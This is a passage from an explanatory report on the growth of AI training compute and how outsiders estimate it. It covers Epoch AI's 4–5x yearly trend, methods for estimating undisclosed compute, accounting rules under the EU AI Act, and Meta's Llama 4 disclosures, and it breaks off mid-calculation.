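# The largest AI training runs of 2024–2026 compared with the trend of 4–5x more compute a year

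## Training compute and the trend of four to five times a year

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers perform to produce an AI model. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that maintains a large public database of AI models, estimates that the training compute of leading models grew four to five times a year between 2010 and 2024. At that pace, it grows by a factor of about 1 million to 10 million in a decade. Researchers follow this number because models with more training compute have generally been more capable. It is harder to establish whether the largest runs of 2024 to 2026 kept up the pace, since most of the companies that ran them (Meta, xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) publish little about how they train their models.

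### What a training run is

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that together turn text into a prediction of what comes next. Training sets these parameters. The model processes text as tokens, which are somewhat shorter than a word on average. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model predicts each token in a very large dataset from the ones before it. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The result is the base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet work well as an assistant.

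Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Developers typically train the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks such as math or programming problems and an algorithm adjusts it according to how well it did. A training run consists of both stages, and for a leading model it uses thousands of chips for weeks or months.

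Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding, so it is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP measures the total amount of work, while the speed of a chip or cluster is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The totals are usually written in scientific notation, where 1e25 means a one followed by 25 zeros. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 1e15 FLOP/s. At that speed, a single H100 would need more than 650 years to perform the 2.1e25 FLOP used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

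Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* recommends FLOP because the unit allows comparisons between models. By contrast, chip-hours depend on the chip, dollars depend on prices, and a parameter count leaves out how much data the model was trained on. However, the database does not adjust for number format, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 16-bit numbers, although chips perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast or more. A FLOP count also does not reflect improvements in method that let a developer reach the same quality with less compute.

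Here, "training compute" means the total compute for a model's final run, including both pretraining and post-training. It excludes experiments and failed runs, which can use considerable compute. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a model's whole development takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, based on evidence from a few models, including GPT-3 and Meta's OPT-175B. Epoch's database lists compute for fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished base model, in a separate column, which matters more as post-training makes up more of the work.

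### The 2024 study

Epoch's study used 333 estimates of training compute for models from 2010 to May 2024, up from 98 in its previous analysis two years earlier. All were "notable" models, which Epoch defines as models that have a highly cited paper, improved on the best result on a recognised benchmark, mattered historically or had many users. The list of notable models is incomplete, and Epoch had no compute estimate for many of them.

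Epoch plotted the logarithm of training compute against release date and fitted a straight line, whose slope gives a constant growth factor per year. To estimate the uncertainty in the slope, it randomly resampled its models many times and refitted the line each time. It did this for four groups: notable models in general, "frontier" models (those in the top ten by training compute when they came out), language models, and the top models of three leading companies.

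| Group | Period (to May 2024) | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | from 2010 | 4.1x | 3.7x–4.6x |
| Frontier models | from 2010 | 5.3x | 4.9x–5.7x |
| Frontier models, recent | from about 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6x–4.9x |
| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5x | 7.4x–12.2x |
| Leading language models, recent | from mid-2020 | 5.0x | 3.1x–7.3x |
| OpenAI's top models | from August 2017 | 5.3x | 2.5x–10.2x |
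| Google DeepMind's top models | from July 2012 | 4.9x | 3.8x–6.1x |
| Meta's top models | from July 2015 | 7.1x | 4.8x–10.1x |

The figure of four to five times a year therefore reflects a judgement about which rows matter most. Epoch's explanation for the higher rate for language models, 9.5x a year, is that they began far behind the rest of the field and grew fast until they caught up, around the release of GPT-3 in 2020. Since then, the ten largest language models have grown at about 5x a year.

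The slowdown among frontier models around 2018 is less settled. Epoch found strong evidence that growth slowed at some point in the decade. Its tentative explanation is that early deep learning experiments were small relative to existing hardware, so researchers could scale them up quickly by using more of it, but beyond roughly 1e22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters. The size of the slowdown depends on whether the analysis includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used most of their training compute on simulated games. Epoch excluded them and estimated growth after 2018 at 4.2x a year. Including them lowers the estimate to 3.3x.

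To check the trend, Epoch projected forward from GPT-3 (3e23 FLOP, May 2020). Growth of 4x a year would put the largest model of March 2023 at 1e25 FLOP, and 5x a year would put it at 3e25. GPT-4, released that month, is estimated at about 2e25. For December 2023 the projection gives 4e25 to 8e25, and the estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra is 5e25. These matches support the trend less than they appear to, because Epoch had derived the growth rates from data that included both models. Using only models from before GPT-3, it found growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier ones. Projections at those two rates put the largest model of March 2023 between about 8e24 and 7e25 FLOP, a more than eightfold range that includes GPT-4 but would also include many other models.

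Epoch AI has since settled on a single headline figure for frontier language models, about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on November 5, 2026, still shows 5x, equivalent to a doubling every 5.2 months. It is unclear how much data from 2026 this figure reflects. The dashboard also puts total growth since 2020 among the five largest models at about 10,000-fold, which would take 5.7 years at 5x a year. That would suggest the fit ends around late 2025. The analyses from April to November 2026 on Epoch's *AI scaling* page cover chip sales, data centres, company spending and similar subjects, and none of them refits the trend in training compute. For notable models of all kinds, Epoch's later figure is 4.4x a year since 2010, compared with 4.1x in the 2024 study.

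### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

The compute used in a training run is the product of four factors: the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, the length of the run, and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of the first three, using 63 frontier models from 2018 onwards.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total |
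|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69x | about 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53x | about 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41x | about 27% |

Because growth factors multiply, each factor's share is its logarithm divided by the sum of all three logarithms, which is about 40% for the factor of 1.69. The three factors multiply to only 3.6x a year, less than the 4.2x that Epoch measured directly for the same models, because the data are incomplete. For some models Epoch knows the number of chips but not the duration, and for others the duration but not the number of chips, so the three trends are based on somewhat different sets of models. For models with all three numbers, the product of the three grew 4.3x a year, close to the direct measurement.

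Google trained a 2016 system on 800 graphics chips, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s in 2024, according to Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*. Epoch reports that GPT-3 took two weeks to train, and Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, reports 90 to 100 days for GPT-4. The H100 is also about eight times as fast as Nvidia's V100 from 2017, which peaks at 1.25e14 FLOP/s in a 16-bit format.

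Utilisation contributes little. Epoch had figures for only 22 models, which suggest that it improved by about 1.1x a year, and left it out of the main analysis. The ranking of the other three factors is reasonably stable, though the share of growth from more chips rises to 48% when counting the five largest models at any time instead of the ten largest.

Training costs have risen as runs use more chips. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of frontier training runs, counting energy and hardware depreciation, had grown 2.4x a year since 2016, and Epoch's dashboard now lists growth of 3.5x a year. Both rates are slower than the growth in compute because each dollar buys faster chips every year.

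### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

A third of the growth came from longer training runs, which can't keep getting longer indefinitely. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) explains why. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants the best possible model by some deadline. Starting earlier gives the developer more months of computing, but starting later allows it to use better chips per dollar and newer methods. If a run lasts L years, one extra month lengthens it by a fraction of 1/(12L). Waiting a month improves the chips and methods by g/12, where g is their combined rate of improvement, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. The two gains are equal when L = 1/g. A developer who trains for longer than that would get a better model by starting later.

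The best length for a training run depends on which trends g includes. With only the improvement in hardware per dollar (g = 0.28), it is 3.6 years. Adding better algorithms (another 0.54) reduces it to 1.2 years, the source of the report's headline limit of 14 to 15 months. Growing budgets give developers another reason to wait, and including them reduces the best length to 6.5 months if a developer cannot add chips during a run. If it can, the best length is 10.2 months, according to a calculation Epoch added to the report in May 2026.

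Algorithms have improved faster than the 2022 report assumed, and Epoch AI later recalculated the limit on run length. It assumed that algorithms improve 3x a year and hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35x a year, which gives a g of 1.4 and a limit of 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Training runs for frontier language models have lengthened by 1.4x a year since 2020. At that rate, they reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

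Many developers apparently do not reason this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a post from a 2023 research mentorship programme involving Epoch, reports correspondence with people associated with EleutherAI, a group that trains open models. They and other researchers did not generally plan runs to get the most compute per dollar, and gave little thought to waiting for better hardware. The post calls the original model flawed but still finds its upper bounds plausible. That assessment seems right, because the formula poorly describes how developers schedule runs but is a fair guide to which schedules will be uncompetitive. Sevilla and colleagues similarly argue that developers who stray far from the optimum will be outclassed, whether or not they have done the calculation. A company that releases a new model every few months has a further reason to avoid a two-year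 run.

Once training runs stop getting longer, all further growth in compute has to come from the chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, a 2025 draft, tried to estimate how fast that growth would be. For 19 frontier models, it calculated the compute that the same hardware would have delivered in exactly one year. This grew 3.2x a year (90% interval 2.3x to 4.3x), compared with 4.8x for actual training compute. The draft separately estimates that the computing power used in frontier runs grew about 2.4x a year. The gap between 3.2x and 2.4x suggests how thin the data are, but either rate would be clearly slower than the past trend. A hundredfold increase takes just under three years at 5x a year, about four at 3.2x, and more than five at 2.4x.

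Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster, either by building bigger clusters or by spreading a run over several sites. But the draft puts growth in the world's stock of Nvidia computing power at only 2.3x a year, so training runs can grow faster than that only by using a larger share of the stock, which cannot continue forever. Epoch AI's 2025 essay *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and deploying the model, which slows the growth of the total stock. Even so, it allows that training runs might keep growing 5x a year for another one or two years if companies shift compute towards them. Companies may choose not to, since a bigger final run leaves less compute for experiments and for serving customers.

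### The trend line from GPT-4

To judge later models one needs a number for each date. GPT-4 is a convenient starting point: it was the first model above 1e25 FLOP, and so at its release the record run, the one with the most training compute up to that date. *Compute-intensive models*, a table of the largest training runs, has it at 2.1e25 FLOP, and OpenAI released it on March 14, 2023. If growth continued from there at a constant rate, the expected training compute is

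C = 2.1e25 × g^t

where t is the time in years since GPT-4's release and g, from here on, is simply the yearly growth factor, 4 or 5. For mid-February 2025, t is 1.93. Four to the power 1.93 is about 14.5, and 14.5 times 2.1e25 is 3.0e26.

| Date | t (years) | At 4x a year | At 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-February 2025 | 1.93 | 3.0e26 | 4.7e26 |
| Early August 2025 | 2.40 | 5.9e26 | 1.0e27 |
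| Early September 2026 | 3.47 | 2.6e27 | 5.6e27 |

By September 2026, a model on the trend would need between 120 and 270 times the training compute of GPT-4. Growth of 5x a year gives about one and a half times as much compute as 4x in early 2025 and more than twice as much by September 2026, so a run can fall short of the 5x trend while keeping up with the 4x trend.

Epoch fitted its lines to dozens of models, so they pass through the middle of the group and no single model moves them far. The line here passes exactly through one record-holding model, so it sets a stricter standard. A later model could be comfortably among the five largest of its time, consistent with Epoch's fit, and still fall below this line. The choice of starting model also matters. Starting from GPT-3 instead, with the same two growth rates, widens the range for September 2026 to between 1.8e27 and 7.4e27 FLOP.

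The table above takes its starting value from GPT-4 and its growth rate from many models. A growth rate fitted to only a few flagship models would be less reliable. When Epoch fitted a trend to OpenAI's five main GPT models alone, it got 10.9x a year, with an interval from 4.0x to 62.6x, and it preferred the 5.3x from a wider set of the company's top models. Epoch estimated GPT-4's training compute from secondhand reports of OpenAI's hardware and training time. If that estimate is off by a factor of two, so is every entry in the table.

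## How training compute is estimated when developers do not disclose it

Developers occasionally publish the training compute of a large model. Inflection AI, for example, reported 1.0e25 FLOP when it announced Inflection-2 in 2023. For most leading models since GPT-4, outsiders have had to estimate it from whatever else the developer revealed. They can get within about 10% if they know the model's size and how much text it processed in training, but with only its test scores they can easily be wrong by a factor of two, and sometimes by a factor of five.

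### Parameters and data

The firmest method counts the operations directly:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of active parameters (those the model uses for each token) and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per active parameter for each token. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. To adjust the model, the backward pass then calculates how the error depends on each layer's parameters and on each layer's inputs. The second result is used to adjust the layer before. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4N, for a total of 6N per token.

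Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B. All 405 billion parameters are active for every token, and the model processed 15.6 trillion tokens in pretraining:

6 × 405e9 × 15.6e12 ≈ 3.8e25 FLOP

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares this with a more detailed calculation, which gives 4.06e25, about 7% more. The simple formula leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others in the text, which takes more compute as texts get longer. Meta used very long texts for only about 5% of Llama's training, so the omission matters little here, but it would matter for a model that trained mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more. Llama's post-training also adds little. Erben and colleagues put its supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers) at about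 3.5e23 FLOP, or 1% of pretraining, though they had to guess how many examples Meta used at each step.

Mixture-of-experts models such as Llama 4 use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For these models, N must be the number of active parameters, because using the total can inflate the estimate many times over.

Most leading developers now publish neither N nor D. Some researchers have tried to estimate the size of closed models by testing what they have memorized. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure. A model cannot deduce an obscure fact, so it has to store it, which takes parameters. A fit of score against size across 93 open models predicts the size of a held-out model with a median error of 1.48x and a 90% interval of about 3x in either direction. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*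 (Nikolić, 2026) instead tests recall of well-known texts and obtains lower bounds on size. Neither test gives the number of training tokens. A mixture-of-experts model can also store facts in parameters that are inactive for most tokens, so a memory test probably reflects its total size more than the N in the formula.

### Chips and time

The second method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, utilisation and the training time. GPT-4 is the best-known case. Erben and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and the run took 90 to 100 days according to Lee. The A100 has a peak speed of 3.12e14 FLOP/s in a 16-bit format, according to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). At full speed for 95 days, the cluster would have performed

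25,000 × 3.12e14 × 95 × 86,400 ≈ 6.4e25 FLOP

Chips never reach full speed in real training runs, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI considers 30–50% utilisation typical of large runs. Its estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4 implies utilisation of about 33%.

A 90-day run at 30% utilisation would use 1.8e25 FLOP, and a 100-day run at 50% would use 3.4e25. So even if the reports are accurate, the estimate could be off by more than half. The larger risk is that the reports are wrong, since OpenAI has not confirmed the number of chips or the duration.

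With newer chips, guessing the wrong number format can also make an estimate wrong by a factor of two, even if the chips, duration and utilisation are right. The size of a cluster gives only an upper limit on the compute used in a run, because developers use part of their hardware for experiments and for serving customers. These problems affect the estimates for xAI's Grok 3, which are based on the company's statements about its cluster.

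When developers disclose enough to use both methods, the results are usually close. Erben and colleagues compared the two on 23 models in Epoch's database and found an average difference of 1.4x. The error is likely to be at least that large when an outsider has to guess some of the inputs.

Epoch prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method usually requires an assumption about utilisation. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulators, who could ask the developer for the actual utilisation and would not need to see the model's design. They propose that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. A large gap between the figures would be a reason to investigate.

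### Cost

Sometimes the only clue is how much the developer spent. Dividing the cost by the price of an hour on one chip gives the number of chip-hours, and the rest of the calculation follows the hardware method:

C = (cost ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

Epoch AI estimated Mistral Large's training compute at 1.1e25 FLOP, using the known training cost and the rates of a cloud provider, Scaleway. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had only comments from Anthropic suggesting a cost of "a few tens of millions of dollars". It converted this cost into a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP and lists the model at 3.4e25, close to the geometric mean of those two figures.

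A ninefold range is easy to reproduce with assumptions that fit the comments. Suppose the run cost $40 million at $4 per H100-hour, which buys 10 million hours. At 30% utilisation in a 16-bit format, that gives 1.1e25 FLOP. If the run instead cost $80 million at $2 per H100-hour and used 8-bit operations at 50% utilisation, the estimate is 1.4e26 FLOP, about 13 times as high.

It is also often unclear whether a stated cost includes items such as failed runs and staff. A company that owns its chips or has a long-term contract pays a different price from a cloud provider's list price.

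Many published cost estimates are also derived from hardware estimates. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and a run of 90 to 165 days, then multiplied the chip-hours by a price per chip-hour to get the cost. Converting that cost back into FLOP would only recover Epoch's assumptions about the cluster. Only a cost that comes from the developer or its accounts is independent evidence.

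### Benchmark scores

The weakest method works backwards from a model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, to the compute behind them.

Epoch AI first collects scores on benchmarks such as MMLU and GPQA, two sets of exam-style questions, for models whose training compute it knows and for models whose compute it wants to estimate. It keeps only the models with known compute that are at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, meaning they score at least as well as a Llama 3 model would with the same compute. Leading closed models are probably at least that efficient, and comparing them with less efficient models would make their compute look too large.

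Epoch then fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to each benchmark separately. The shape reflects the fact that scores cannot fall much below random guessing or rise above 100%. In its simplest form the curve is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + b × ln C

where y is the score as a fraction, after correcting for guessing, and a and b are fitted constants. For a model with unknown compute, Epoch puts in its score and solves for C. Each benchmark gives a different answer, and the estimate is the median of them all. Where it has other evidence, such as the size of the developer's clusters, it combines this with the result.

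The method is least reliable near the top of the curve, where a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in compute. Going from 90% to 92% changes the left-hand side of the equation about three times as much as going from 50% to 52%, so the same two points of noise produce about three times the error in ln C. Benchmarks that leading models have nearly solved are therefore of little use for these estimates.

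Epoch does not apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. These steps raise their scores through computation at the time of use rather than in training. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), a study of how much scale and proprietary methods contribute to performance, also excludes reasoning models because its data do not cover this extra computation. This has become a serious limitation because most flagship models since 2025 are reasoning models.

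To test the method, Epoch removed models with known training compute from the data, refitted the curves and estimated those models' compute from their scores. On average the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1x to 5.0x. The method estimated Llama 3 405B at 2.6e25 FLOP, compared with a true figure of 3.8e25, and Alibaba's Qwen-2 at 3.4e24, compared with 3.0e24. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, was 4.6e24, more than four times the true 1.0e24.

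An error of 2.2x is small enough to tell GPT-3 from GPT-4 but too large to rank models of the same generation. Epoch used benchmark scores to estimate GPT-4o's training compute at 3.8e25 FLOP. If that figure is off by a factor of five, the true figure could be anywhere from 7.6e24 FLOP, about a third of the estimate for GPT-4, to 1.9e26 FLOP, nine times that estimate. The test may also understate the error for newer models, because it covers models similar in age and scale to those on the curve.

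For newer models, this method mostly overestimates training compute. A model's score depends on its training compute and on how efficiently the developer used it, and efficiency improves every year. If the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of a each year, a model trained with compute C and released t years after those on the curve will score like an older model trained with C × a^t, and the method will return that larger number. At 3x a year, the rate Epoch assumed when it calculated how long a training run should last, an 18-month gap inflates the estimate about fivefold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates efficiency gains of about sixfold a year, which would inflate it almost 15-fold.

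In principle one could divide out the bias, but the correction would be as uncertain as the rate of progress. For this reason, Epoch declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's training compute from its scores. It concluded only that Google had probably used more than 1e25 FLOP, given the model's performance and Google's resources. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of training compute for Claude models have typically been too high, which the bias may help explain.

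Such estimates also cannot be used to test how performance depends on compute, because they already rely on an assumed relationship between the two. Epoch marks them in its database so that researchers can filter them out.

### What the confidence labels mean

Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three labels. It defines each label as a 90% interval, so about nine in ten true values should fall within the interval.

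| Label | Range | Typical evidence | Equivalent on the 5x trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3x either way | Developer reports the figure, or everything except utilisation | 8 months either way |
| Likely | within 10x | An important detail is ambiguous, such as the number format | 17 months |
| Speculative | within about 31x | Credible guesses about hardware and training time | 26 months |

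The last column converts each range into time. If training compute grows 5x a year, a threefold error corresponds to about eight months of growth. By September 2026, the trend lines for 4x and 5x a year are only about a factor of two apart, so even a Confident estimate of a single model's compute is generally too imprecise to tell which rate the model kept up with. It is precise enough to support statements such as "Llama 3.1 405B used more than 1e25 FLOP", since a third of 3.8e25 is still above 1e25. A Likely estimate is usually enough to tell which generation a model belongs to, but a Speculative one is hardly enough for that.

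The labels are coarse, however. Epoch's example of a Speculative entry is GPT-4. Taken literally, the label means that GPT-4's training compute could be anywhere from 7e23 to 6.5e26 FLOP. The lower end is only about twice the compute of GPT-3, which is implausible for a much stronger model reportedly trained on a 25,000-chip cluster. A label also reflects the least certain of up to three values (training compute, parameters and dataset size), so it can understate how certain the compute figure is. It is best to treat the label as a description of the evidence and then check the inputs to the estimate.

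Epoch's separate 2025 list of models above 1e25 FLOP divides them into "High-precision", "Low-precision" and "Speculative". GPT-4 is "Low-precision". Several "Speculative" models, including o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no compute figure, and Epoch says only that they probably exceeded the threshold.

### What goes into the total

Two accurate estimates can disagree because they count different things. Epoch AI counts pretraining and post-training but not supporting work such as generating data. For the JRC, the European Commission's in-house science service, Erben and colleagues wrote a fuller set of rules on what to count, to help apply the EU's AI Act. The act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP, so providers near that level need to know what to include. The rules are a proposal by outside experts, and publishing the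 study does not mean the Commission has adopted them.

Under the proposal, a computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it produces material for those updates that depends on the model's current state. Other work, including failed runs and experiments, does not count.

| Item | Epoch AI | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit and 16-bit operations | Count equally | Count equally |
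| Post-training, including RL | Count | Count, including the model's own attempts |
| Pretraining of a reused base model | Count | Count once |
| Generating reusable synthetic data | Leave out | Leave out |
| Running a teacher model | Leave out | Count |
| Training a teacher model | Leave out | Leave out, unless it learns alongside the student |

**Number formats.** Erben and colleagues argue for counting operations equally in every number format because, for the same number of operations, more precise numbers improve a model very little. That is reasonable for judging capability, but a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit operations can roughly double its FLOP without adding chips or training time, so part of any growth in training compute may come from the change of format. Equal counting also becomes awkward for experimental models that use 1-bit numbers. Erben and colleagues suggest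 that the 6 in the formula could fall as low as 0.16 for these models, but they derive this figure from energy use rather than from a count of operations.

In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at tasks can take far more computation than the training updates that follow. Erben and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move by search took about 5.4e13 FLOP, while training on the move took about 1e11. Counting only the updates would miss more than 99% of the compute. The proposal therefore also counts the compute used for the games, which depended on the state of the system at the time.

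Estimates of a language model's RL compute also depend on whether the developer measures it in chip-time or in FLOP. Generating text one token at a time often uses a chip's arithmetic units poorly, so a chip-hour yields fewer operations than in pretraining. If pretraining and RL each take half of the chip-time, with utilisation of 40% in pretraining and 10% in RL, then RL accounts for only a fifth of the run's FLOP. A company that says it used "as much compute" for RL as for pretraining could mean equal chip-time or equal FLOP.

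Whether to count compute used after pretraining once made little difference. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting pretraining alone, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1%. A year later, an essay by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind reported that the RL behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero had taken about a fifth as much compute as its base model's pretraining. It also estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. That pace could not last long, but it made pretraining alone a poor measure of the total. The JRC proposal would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20% of training compute. An RL stage as large as R1-Zero's would be about one sixth of the total, so developers could skip tracking it in detail unless a regulator asked them to.

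Developers can continue training an old base model instead of starting again. Suppose the old model took 5e25 FLOP and the new training adds 1e25. Epoch would list the new model at 6e25, although five sixths of that compute was used earlier, perhaps years earlier. This total is the right measure of how much computation went into the model, but it can mislead about whether training runs are growing, because a release may look like a large new run when most of its compute is old. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a release has a new base model.

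The rules become less consistent when a developer combines several models. For merged models that share a base, Erben and colleagues count the base once and add each model's separate training. But for a mixture-of-experts model that starts from ten models of 1e25 FLOP each, they suggest counting only the largest, which gives 1e25 FLOP instead of 1e26. They acknowledge that a developer could hide compute this way and recommend revisiting the rule if anyone does.

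Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. For phi-4, a small Microsoft model, generating this data took compute equal to about 25% of the pretraining budget, which the essay by Epoch and Google DeepMind writers describes as a relatively extreme case. Erben and colleagues would exclude this compute from the total because developers can reuse the data for other models, as they can with human text, and because auditors would struggle to trace which model wrote it. But recital 111 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count towards total training compute.

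Teacher models can change the figure much more. In distillation, a smaller student model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger teacher. A teacher that is no longer being trained runs only the forward pass, which takes two operations per active parameter for each token. If the teacher is ten times the size of the student and processes all of the student's training tokens, it performs 2 × 10N × D = 20ND operations. Epoch would list only the student's own 6ND, while the JRC proposal would count 26ND, more than four times as much. Neither figure includes the compute used to train the teacher.

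Published comparisons do not always count compute the same way for every model. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report for a small language model, includes a chart of models by training compute. The figure for Limite covers pretraining, distillation and fine-tuning but leaves out RL, while the figure for a rival, MiniCPM5 2B, covers only a middle stage of training with 1 trillion tokens. The chart's notes list these differences, but the models' positions on the chart are still not comparable.

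## Llama 4 and what Meta disclosed

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on April 5, 2025, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth. Of the five companies' flagship models, these are the most recent whose training compute outsiders can calculate with little guesswork. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gives the number of active parameters for all three. The model card for Scout and Maverick (Meta, 2025) adds token counts and the chip-hours used in pretraining.

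Few Western developers publish this much about large models. Epoch AI's 2025 list has 33 models above 1e25 FLOP. The Western ones whose compute was estimated from parameters and data are mainly Llama 3.1 405B, Behemoth and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B. Anyone can download the weights (trained parameters) of Scout and Maverick and check the models' size, but they can't check the token counts this way. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* repeats those counts, but its source is Meta's own model card.

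### Scout and Maverick

Both released models are mixture-of-experts models with 17 billion active parameters. Scout has 109 billion parameters in total and Maverick has 400 billion. In Maverick's mixture-of-experts layers, each token passes through one shared expert and one of 128 others. Meta pretrained Scout on about 40 trillion tokens and Maverick on about 22 trillion. At six operations per active parameter per token, that gives

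Scout: 6 × 17e9 × 40e12 ≈ 4.1e24 FLOP

Maverick: 6 × 17e9 × 22e12 ≈ 2.2e24 FLOP

Using Maverick's total parameters by mistake would give 5.3e25 FLOP, about 24 times too much.

As a rough check, each model's FLOP can be divided by its chip time to get the average speed per chip, which should be a believable fraction of the H100's 16-bit peak of about 1e15 FLOP/s.

| | Scout | Maverick |
|---|---|---|
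| H100-hours in pretraining | 5.0 million | 2.38 million |
| Implied speed per chip (FLOP/s) | 2.3e14 | 2.6e14 |
| Share of 16-bit peak | 23% | 26% |

Both shares are somewhat below the 30–50% that Epoch considers typical of large runs, which is plausible because mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently. If the token counts were several times too high or too low, the implied speeds would not be believable.

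The hardware method can overestimate compute. An outsider who knew only Scout's chip-hours and assumed 30–50% utilisation in a 16-bit format would have estimated 5.4e24 to 9.0e24 FLOP, up to 2.2 times the actual figure. Assuming 8-bit operations would double the estimate. Meta says it used the 8-bit format FP8 in training but gives details only for Behemoth, so it is unclear which peak speed applies to the smaller models.

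These figures cover pretraining only. Meta did not say how much compute it then used for fine-tuning on a small set of hard examples, reinforcement learning and a short final round of training on preferences between answers. The figures also leave out attention operations and the separately trained vision encoder, which processes images. Attention probably adds more compute for Scout, which Meta trained with texts of up to 256,000 tokens, and may partly explain Scout's lower implied speed. The true totals are somewhat higher, but probably not by enough to change the comparison with Llama 3.1 405B.

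Meta used 3.8e25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. Llama 4 Scout took about 11% as much compute and Llama 4 Maverick about 6%. Meta trained both on more data than Llama 3.1 405B, but cut the active parameters from 405 billion to 17 billion. Maverick still outperformed Llama 3.1 405B on most of the tests in the model card.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | Scout | Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
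| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.8e25 | 4.1e24 | 2.2e24 |
| **Base model** | | | |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 61.6 | 58.2 | 62.9 |
| MATH | 53.5 | 50.3 | 61.2 |
| MBPP (programming) | 74.4 | 67.8 | 77.6 |
| TydiQA (multilingual) | 34.3 | 31.5 | 31.7 |
| **After post-training** | | | |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 49.0 | 57.2 | 69.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 27.7 | 32.8 | 43.4 |

Meta chose and ran these tests, so they may favor the newer models. Even so, an outsider who estimated Maverick's training compute from its base-model scores would have gotten a figure close to Llama 3.1 405B's, about 17 times too high. Maverick also beat Scout on every test in the table with roughly half the compute. It has nearly four times as many total parameters as Scout, and Meta trained it partly on outputs from Behemoth, whose training compute is not included in Maverick's total.

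### Behemoth

Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters and nearly 2 trillion in total. Meta says that its overall data mixture for Llama 4 contained more than 30 trillion tokens. If Behemoth processed 30 trillion, its pretraining took

6 × 288e9 × 30e12 ≈ 5.2e25 FLOP

That is 23 times as much as Maverick and 1.4 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch lists the same figure and calls it preliminary, because Meta was still training the model when it announced it.

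Epoch also classes the estimate as "High-precision", which seems generous. The 30 trillion tokens are the size of the data mixture for the whole family, but Maverick processed 22 trillion tokens and Scout processed 40 trillion. Behemoth's pretraining would have taken 3.8e25 FLOP with Maverick's token count, the same as Llama 3.1 405B, and 6.9e25 FLOP with Scout's.

Meta also reported that it pretrained Behemoth on 32,000 chips, each performing 390 trillion operations per second. The cluster's speed was therefore

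32,000 × 3.9e14 ≈ 1.25e19 FLOP/s

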